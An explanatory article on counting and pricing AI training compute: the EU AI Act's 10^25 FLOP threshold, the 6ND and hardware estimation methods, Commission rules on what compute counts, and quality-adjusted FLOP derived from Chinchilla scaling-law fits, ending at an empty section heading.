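# Quality-adjusted training compute and the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run

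## What a training run of 10^25 operations is

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models from different years and companies, regulators use it to identify models that need closer oversight, and forecasters use it to estimate what a model costs to build. European Union law attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

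### Training, and the unit that measures it

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called the architecture. Training sets the parameters. In rough outline, a computer training a language model takes a batch of text, uses the current parameters to predict each next piece of it, and measures the error in its predictions, called the loss. It then works backwards through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in large tables.

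Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation with a limited number of digits. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count measures the total amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

The usual example comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds), so a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s one week, or 5,300 of them ten weeks. Both runs perform the same number of operations, but the first performs them ten times as fast.

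People confuse the number of operations with the number per second, partly because "FLOPs" can be read as a plural or as "per second"; Heim and Koessler recommend writing FLOP for the amount. A September 2026 article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, described the EU's 10^25 threshold as a number of operations per second. A machine that fast would need about 32 billion A100s and would finish the run in one second. Rules can use either unit, which adds to the confusion. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It also covered cloud providers with clusters above 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A cluster running at 10^20 operations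 per second would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours.

### Accelerators, nodes, clusters and precision

Ordinary computer processors are too slow for this work, so developers use accelerators. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) defines these as dedicated processors optimised for a high number of calculations. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A node is one server that holds several accelerators, usually eight, connected by very fast links. A cluster is a group of many nodes on a shared network.

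The network between nodes is slower than the links inside a node, so in a large run the chips spend part of their time exchanging results or waiting for them, and none stays near its top speed for long. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The A100 example above leaves out utilisation (Heim and Koessler note that their explanation is simplified), so 53,000 chip-weeks is the minimum on that hardware, and real runs need more.

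Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. BF16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits increases rounding error, but it also reduces the data to move and allows simpler circuits, so a chip that supports FP8 can typically perform about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16. A chip's quoted speed is therefore hard to interpret unless the precision is also given.

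### Why people price this particular number

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51(1), such a model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

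According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. It can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones despite its training compute, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers who break the rules for general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

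Cost was part of the case for the threshold from the start. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, cited the research group Epoch AI in putting the cost of a run at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list as an advantage of using compute that it tracks the money invested in a model, so a threshold applies the rules to the developers with the most resources. That argument holds only as long as such a run remains expensive. Heim and Koessler warn that as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will catch more and more developers with modest means.

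Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act. Whether it should, and in which direction, is disputed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving it either way. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which favors lowering the threshold. They would see reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to be fairly harmless, or if it burdens small developers for little gain in safety.

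The right threshold depends largely on its purpose. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, which would require raising it as the frontier advances. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. The compute of the largest runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow by the same factor of ten in roughly twenty months.

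The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change the figure. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the consolidated law as of that day, still shows 10^25 and marks no amendment. The compliance firm Holistic AI's *Article 51* page also describes the article as unchanged since its adoption.

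A delegated act after July would not appear in that consolidated text, but there is little sign of one. The latest Commission notice on the subject, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026), lists the topics before the Commission's expert advisers, including model evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, and the threshold is not among them. It seems safe to treat 10^25 as the legal threshold in late 2026, but it could change later.

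### From operations to dollars

The cost of a run follows from one identity:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The product in the brackets is the number of useful operations one accelerator performs in an hour, which is 3,600 seconds. Dividing the training run's total operations by this number gives chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. The last term converts chip-hours into money. Each step of an estimate supplies one term.

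| Term | Unit | Step that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | FLOP | Counting the run, from the model and its data or from the hardware, with any adjustment for quality or better algorithms |
| Peak speed | FLOP/s per chip | Choosing an accelerator and a precision |
| Utilisation | Share between 0 and 1 | Measuring comparable runs on that chip and number of nodes |
| Price per chip-hour | Dollars | Finding a rental price, or spreading the purchase price over the hardware's life and adding running costs |

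At peak speed, an A100 performs 1.12 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP would take 8.9 million chip-hours. At 50 per cent utilisation, a round number chosen for illustration, they would take 17.8 million. Each dollar in the hourly price of a chip therefore adds $17.8 million to the cost of the run. At one to five dollars an hour, the run would cost tens of millions of dollars, the same order of magnitude as the Commission's figure.

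The identity does not include the length of the run or the size of the cluster. A thousand nodes with eight A100s each would need about 93 days for those 17.8 million chip-hours, and two thousand nodes would need half as long at the same cost if utilisation stayed the same. Utilisation usually falls as the cluster grows, which raises the cost of the run.

Because the identity is true by definition, all the error in an estimate comes from its inputs, and the errors multiply. An analyst who overstates utilisation by a third and uses half the true price will estimate less than two-fifths of the true cost. The estimate covers only the chip time for the counted operations, so it excludes salaries, failed runs and smaller experiments unless the analyst adds them separately.

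### One count, many models and many bills

Two models can each take 10^25 FLOP to train and still differ a good deal in quality. The most familiar reason is algorithmic progress, which lets later teams get more out of each operation. A developer can also divide the compute badly, training too large a model on too little data or too small a model on too much.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually takes only around 1 per cent of the main run's operations. Two models trained with the same 10^25 FLOP could therefore differ widely in capability, even though their total operation counts are almost the same. Erben and colleagues add that the link between the main run's compute and capability has weakened, because newer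 models gain part of their ability from extra computation while they answer and from training data produced by other models.

Critics take this as a reason to distrust the number. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cites Pixelfly, a training method that kept accuracy on a standard image-recognition test while cutting the number of parameters by 68 per cent on average. (The paper also reports a 200 per cent cut in training operations, which cannot be right, since a cut cannot exceed 100 per cent.) Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, but argue that a first filter must be easy to measure before a model is finished, and that closer tests can follow. This seems sound as an argument about regulation, but it does not help anyone estimate how good a model a given sum will buy. For that purpose, researchers convert the raw count into quality-adjusted FLOP, the compute that a well-proportioned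 run in a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

The cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run varies for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Under Article 51(2), operations count equally at any precision, so 10^25 operations in FP8 are treated the same as 10^25 in BF16, even though the FP8 run may take half as many chip-hours. Utilisation matters just as much. On A100s, the same training compute takes nearly 30 million chip-hours at 30 per cent utilisation and fewer than 15 million at 60 per cent.

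### What forecasters want the price for

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates past trends to a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. This extrapolation gives little indication of who will build them. A forecaster who knows the price of such a run can compare it with the budgets of companies, universities and governments to estimate which could pay for one, and from what year.

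In the simplest model, if a run costs C today and the cost halves every h years, a developer with a budget B can afford it after h × log2(C/B) years. For example, if the run costs $50 million, the developer has $12.5 million, and the cost halves every two years, the wait is four years. With a halving time of three years, the wait is six years. A temporary rise in hardware prices would make it longer.

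The date when a given budget can pay for 10^25 FLOP depends on chips, utilisation and prices. A developer who only wants a model as good as one that took 10^25 FLOP in some earlier year also benefits from improvements in algorithms since then, so the same budget will be enough sooner.

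## Counting the operations in a training run

Few developers publish the number of operations in a training run, so analysts usually have to estimate it. They can do this from the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Meta disclosed enough to do both for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024.

### Counting from the model

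A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. As a token passes forward through the model, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations count as 2 FLOP per parameter.

The backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter. The computer spends 2 of them on working out how the loss depends on the inputs to each layer, because the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. It spends the other 2 on working out how the loss depends on the parameter itself and adding the answer to the total for the batch. Forward and backward together come to 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

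training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is usually estimated as 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The run therefore took about 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports and is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

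Sometimes a developer freezes part of a model and trains only the rest. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP per token for a frozen parameter, instead of 6 for a trained one, because the computer still has to pass signals through it in both directions. By that formula, training only a tenth of a model's parameters takes 4.2 FLOP per parameter per token, 30 per cent less than training all of them.

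The 6ND rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. The number of operations in attention depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Meta trained Llama mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of the training on sequences of 131,000. Erben and colleagues' detailed count for this run is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, around 7 per cent more than the 6ND count. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for the same model gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9 per cent more than 6ND, which would bring the whole run to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

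The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept 6ND for some large models, but the footnote that defines "large" seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input. For an input of 8,192 tokens, one-twelfth is 683, and every language model has more parameters than that. The test makes sense if it refers to the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Large models have widths in the thousands. On that reading, 6ND gets less accurate as inputs get longer. Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens.

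### Models that use only some of their parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token uses every parameter. Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N in the formula should count only the active parameters.

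Counting total instead of active parameters can greatly overstate the compute used to train a mixture-of-experts model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model from the company Reflection, with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. It was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the main run, in which a model learns to predict text. With active parameters, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Using total parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 21 times too high.

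The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters and is offered only for dense models. For any other model, a provider would use the more general form in the same annex, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

By this formula, a run of 10^25 FLOP could train a dense model of 107 billion parameters on the same 15.6 trillion tokens as Llama, or a model as large as Llama on 4.1 trillion tokens. With the same compute, a mixture of experts with as many active parameters as Beam could train on 71 trillion tokens.

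### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

If a developer used different numbers of chips at different times, the Commission's guidelines let it calculate each period separately and add up the results. For a mix of chip types, the developer uses the average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

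Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), a model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s for training the 405B model. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16. Running at that speed throughout, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The operation count for the model is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the chips averaged about 35 per cent of peak speed.

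This is lower than the utilisation Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which was 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384 chips, and 38 per cent in the final stage with long sequences. Most of the gap probably comes from two differences in what the figures cover.

One reason for the gap is downtime. Meta measured utilisation while the run was working, but chip failures and maintenance interrupted it at least once a day. Meta reports that over 90 per cent of the time went to useful training. If the model card's chip-hours include the lost time, 41 per cent utilisation while running becomes about 37 per cent overall. The other reason is attention, which Meta's utilisation figure probably includes and 6ND leaves out. With the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, the run used 37 per cent of peak, which matches the figure adjusted for downtime.

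They agree somewhat more closely than the evidence justifies, because "over 90 per cent" is a lower bound, Meta does not break down the chip-hours by number of chips, and the total may include some work after pre-training. Still, no large part of the gap remains unexplained.

In a cost estimate, the operation count and the utilisation figure have to follow the same convention. An analyst who divided Llama's 6ND count by 41 per cent of peak speed would get 26 million chip-hours, 16 per cent fewer than Meta used.

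### Where the two methods disagree

The hardware method is sensitive to precision. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100 in FP8, about twice its BF16 speed, so mistaking a BF16 run for an FP8 run, with the same utilisation, would double the count. When chips handle jobs at different precisions at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the lowest precision, though they accept that this may overstate the total.

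Assumed utilisation is another source of error. To illustrate the method, the Commission uses a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, assumes 50 per cent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same assumption would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about 45 per cent above its 6ND count. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models, so an analyst who knows only the chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of up to three.

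A developer can apply 6ND before training starts, and can use it to calculate the compute for each stage or technique separately. The hardware method works for any training technique, because they all use chips. But it can't separate two jobs that share a chip, and it misses computation on machines the developer doesn't control, such as those running another company's model. Outsiders often find hardware easier to check, because companies tend to guard details of their models and data more closely than the size of their clusters.

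Erben and colleagues compare the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 ± 0.68. They recommend calculating both and taking the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two numbers divided by their sum and always lies closer to the smaller number. This seems at odds with their advice on precision, which errs on the high side, but the effect is small. For two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, the harmonic mean is 1.17 times the lower one, and the ordinary average is 1.2 times.

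### What the Commission includes

Both methods count the operations in a given piece of work, but neither determines which work to include in a model's total. After pre-training a modern model, developers fine-tune it and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Some of the training text may come from other models, and the developer will have run many experiments during development, some of which failed.

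The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes any operation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, as in pre-training and fine-tuning. Providers must also count the operations used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model, if that data is not publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations used to generate all 100.

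Generating text takes only forward passes, which use about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. If the generating model is as large as the one being trained, generating the Commission's 100 samples takes about three times as many FLOP as training on the 10 chosen ones.

The Commission lets providers leave out several other things:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public text
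- evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments, if the only benefit is what people learned from them
- training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning
- training the larger model in distillation, a technique in which one model learns to imitate another
- repeating a calculation to save memory, instead of storing its result.

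By the same reasoning, a failed pre-training run would not count if the developer threw the parameters away and started again. If the developer resumed from an earlier saved version, the compute used to reach that version would count, because those parameters went into the final model. The annex does not discuss this case.

Erben and colleagues, part of a group of experts advising the Commission, propose a narrower test in Annex 1 of their study. It counts computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training signals specific to the model's current state.

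| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted under the general rule | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Not counted if the data are reusable |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training the larger model in distillation | Not counted | Left as an open question |
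| Failed experiments | Not counted if only people learned from them | Not counted |

The main disagreement is over private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues argue that a rule should treat companies alike whether they generate such data themselves or get it from elsewhere, since both use compute to train on it. The Commission's rule covers private data that a provider buys, but the buyer may not know how much compute the seller used. The Commission could not easily exclude synthetic data generation altogether, because recital 111 of the AI Act lists it among the activities that count. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

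A budget based on the legal count alone will be too low, because the excluded work still costs money.

### Reinforcement learning and the margin of error

The Commission's annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning. Under the general rule, both the updates and the model's attempts at the tasks should count, because the attempts are made only to improve the model. Erben and colleagues explicitly include reinforcement learning loops, but admit they know little about how companies run them.

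For Beam, applying 6ND to the pre-training tokens alone would miss what may be the larger part of the compute. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the 10^25 threshold. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over four weeks, or about 7.1 million chip-hours if every chip ran throughout. To bring the total to 10^25, each chip would have had to average about 260 trillion useful FLOP per second. Llama's H100s averaged 380 to 430 trillion while running, and the GB300 is a newer and faster chip. But much of reinforcement learning is generating text, which usually uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so the total could fall on either side of the threshold.

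The Commission allows for some of this uncertainty. Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they document their assumptions and, in their best judgement, the true number is within 30 per cent of the one they report. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true number could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. A model is clearly on one side of the 10^25 threshold only if its estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above about 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP.

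The margin is narrow compared with the typical gap between the two methods. If their estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 and the provider reports the lower one, the higher one is 40 per cent above it and outside the margin. If the provider reports the harmonic mean instead, the lower estimate is 14 per cent below the reported number and the higher one is 20 per cent above it. This is a better argument for averaging than any Erben and colleagues give.

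### Estimating models whose developers disclose little

For many leading models, outsiders know neither the number of parameters nor the chip-hours. In these cases Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, estimates the compute from how well the model performs. It gathers scores on standard tests, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions), for models whose training compute is known. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates compute to the score. It then uses each curve to estimate compute from the score of the model whose compute is unknown, and takes the median of the estimates.

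To account for progress in algorithms, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

To test the method, Epoch removed models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

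Errors of this size matter most near the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the threshold. The method would have made the same mistake with a smaller Llama 3 model, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25.

Most of the errors in the test were overestimates, plausibly because the method makes models that are more efficient than those used to fit the curve look as if they used more compute than they did. Epoch gives this as its reason for not applying the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had estimated this way. A score-based estimate is therefore partly a measure of quality, expressed in FLOP. This makes it suitable for comparing models but less suitable for calculating chip-hours.

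Epoch lists 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total in late 2026 is almost certainly higher.

Epoch labels 9 of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. Most of the high-precision estimates use a known number of parameters and tokens, as with Llama 3.1 405B. The speculative group includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which Epoch puts above 10^25 FLOP because they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and because OpenAI has plenty of chips.

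Some entries near 10^25 FLOP depend on judgement. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch lists the model at 10^25 FLOP, because Inflection had reported that figure for the model's weaker predecessor and Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much.

Epoch used the cost identity to estimate the training compute of Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. It combined the known cost of training with the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway to get 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Using that estimate to check a cost model would be circular, because it already includes a price assumption.

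## Adjusting the count for the quality of the model

The raw count C feeds straight into the price of a run. To compare the quality of models as well, analysts multiply it by two factors and get quality-adjusted FLOP, the compute that an ideal run of equal quality would need:

quality-adjusted FLOP = C × η × χ

The factor η (eta) is the share of compute left after losses from training on poorly connected hardware. If slow links separate groups of accelerators, each group typically trains its own copy of the model for a while before the system merges the copies, and merging may lose some of the work. The loss can be small. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that one such method, DiLoCo, beat ordinary training in its tests with over 100 times less communication. The examples below assume a single cluster, where η is 1.

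A low η means that the model learned less from the operations the chips performed. It does not mean that the chips ran slowly, which would show up as low utilisation.

The factor χ (chi) corrects for a poor split between model size and training data. It equals the least compute needed to reach the same loss, divided by the raw count C. A run with χ = 0.5 produced a model that a better-proportioned run could have matched with half the operations. The developer still pays for every operation, so the cost identity should use C, not the adjusted count.

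### The scaling law

To calculate χ, analysts need a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The usual choice is a scaling law from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of training, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND rule. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the finite amount of training text. Researchers fit the five constants E, A, α, B and β to the results of many small runs.

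With C fixed and C = 6ND, a developer who adds 1 per cent more parameters has to give up about 1 per cent of the tokens. The extra parameters shrink the model term by about α per cent of itself, and the missing tokens raise the data term by about β per cent of itself. The loss is lowest when these two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The same condition holds for the smallest run that reaches a given loss. If a run met the loss target but not this condition, the developer could shift compute between parameters and tokens, get a lower loss, and then shrink the run until the loss was back at the target. That gives a recipe for χ:

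1. Calculate the model term and the data term for the actual run and add them. Call the sum R, the reducible loss.
2. Divide R in the optimal proportions. The model term gets β/(α + β) of it and the data term gets α/(α + β).
3. Solve each term for its size: N* = (A(α + β)/(βR))^(1/α) and D* = (B(α + β)/(αR))^(1/β).
4. Divide the compute of that run by the compute of the actual one: χ = N*D*/(ND).

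E drops out because it is the same for both runs. The formula gives the model's loss from N and D, so there is no need to measure it, but χ is then only as accurate as the fitted constants.

A shorter way to calculate χ uses the fact that, for optimal runs, R is proportional to C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses this form for models trained on images and text. χ therefore equals (R of the best run with the same compute ÷ R of the actual run)^(1/γ). With typical constants, 1/γ is between 5 and 7, so a 1 per cent error in the reducible loss causes an error of 5 to 7 per cent in χ.

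### Two fits to the same experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Developers had therefore trained most large models of the time on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

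Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the results. In all three estimates, parameters and tokens grow at roughly equal rates, with the optimal model size rising as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively.

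Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at scale. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, though Hoffmann and colleagues point out that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

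In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a problem with the fitted formula. DeepMind had not published the underlying data, so the team reconstructed 245 data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot. They left out five runs with very little data per parameter and refitted the same formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
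|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Optimal tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

The original constants imply 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and the results of its other two methods. The main cause was a fault in the fitting, which one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed. The software averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made them so small that the search stopped before reaching the best values. The fault also explains the paper's narrow confidence intervals, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs.

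Rounding made the problem worse. The body of the DeepMind paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. Using the rounded value raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 10^11 tokens.

The replication is the better guide because its fit converged and agrees with the evidence from Chinchilla, but it isn't precise. B could easily be half or one and a half times the value in the table, and for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit.

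### A 70-billion-parameter model trained with 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer spends 10^25 FLOP on a dense model with 70 billion parameters. By the 6ND rule the model sees 10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^10) = 2.4 × 10^13 tokens. That is 24 trillion, or 340 per parameter. Following the recipe with each set of constants gives these results:

| Quantity | Replication | Original fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model term, A/N^α | 0.0815 | 0.0852 |
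| Data term, B/D^β | 0.0267 | 0.0635 |
| Reducible loss R | 0.1082 | 0.1486 |
| Parameters of the smallest equal run | 212 billion | 137 billion |
| Tokens of the smallest equal run | 3.7 trillion | 10.2 trillion |
| Quality-adjusted FLOP | 4.7 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| χ | 0.47 | 0.84 |

With the replication's constants, a model three times as large and trained on less than a sixth of the text would reach the same loss with 47 per cent of the compute. With the original constants, the run looks only slightly wasteful. The rounded exponents in the body of the DeepMind paper give χ = 0.92, which is almost no correction.

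The two fits give nearly the same model term but different estimates of how much the model could still gain from more text. The data term is more than twice as large in the original fit, so under that fit the last trillions of tokens were still improving the model.

The previous section gave other dense models that a developer could train with 10^25 FLOP. With the replication's constants they compare as follows:

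| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 10 | 0.98 |
| 312 billion (the optimum) | 5.3 trillion | 17 | 1.00 |
| 107 billion | 15.6 trillion | 146 | 0.67 |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 340 | 0.47 |

Using their runs at fixed model sizes and not the faulty fit, Hoffmann and colleagues also projected an optimum of 280 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens for 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

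A developer can miss the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters by a fair margin with little reduction in quality-adjusted compute. Llama 3.1 405B, with 39 tokens per parameter, has a χ of 0.94, so its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP count as about 3.6 × 10^25 after adjustment.

*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) simplifies the calculation by assuming that α and β are equal, which is roughly true in most fits. It derives the extra compute that a smaller model needs to match an optimal one, and χ is the inverse of that. Its result can be rearranged as

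χ = (2 ÷ (v^(a/2) + v^(−a/2)))^(2/a)

where a is the common exponent and v is the run's ratio of tokens to parameters divided by the optimal ratio. With a = 0.35, the value used in the paper, a run at twice the optimal ratio has a χ of 0.96. At ten times the ratio it is 0.64, and at a hundred times 0.19. The penalty is the same for missing in either direction.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, an optimal ratio of 20 makes v equal to 17 and χ about 0.51, close to the full calculation. The optimal ratio is uncertain, though, and χ would be 0.68 if it were 40 and 0.21 if it were 4. Besiroglu and colleagues give that range of ratios for somewhat larger runs, so it probably overstates the uncertainty at 10^25 FLOP, but this formula still can't give χ more precisely than "about a half".

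Undertrained models also have low values. Gopher has a χ of 0.50 under the replication's constants. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the same equal-loss comparison and found that moving from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's cut the compute developers needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters).

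### Why developers overtrain on purpose

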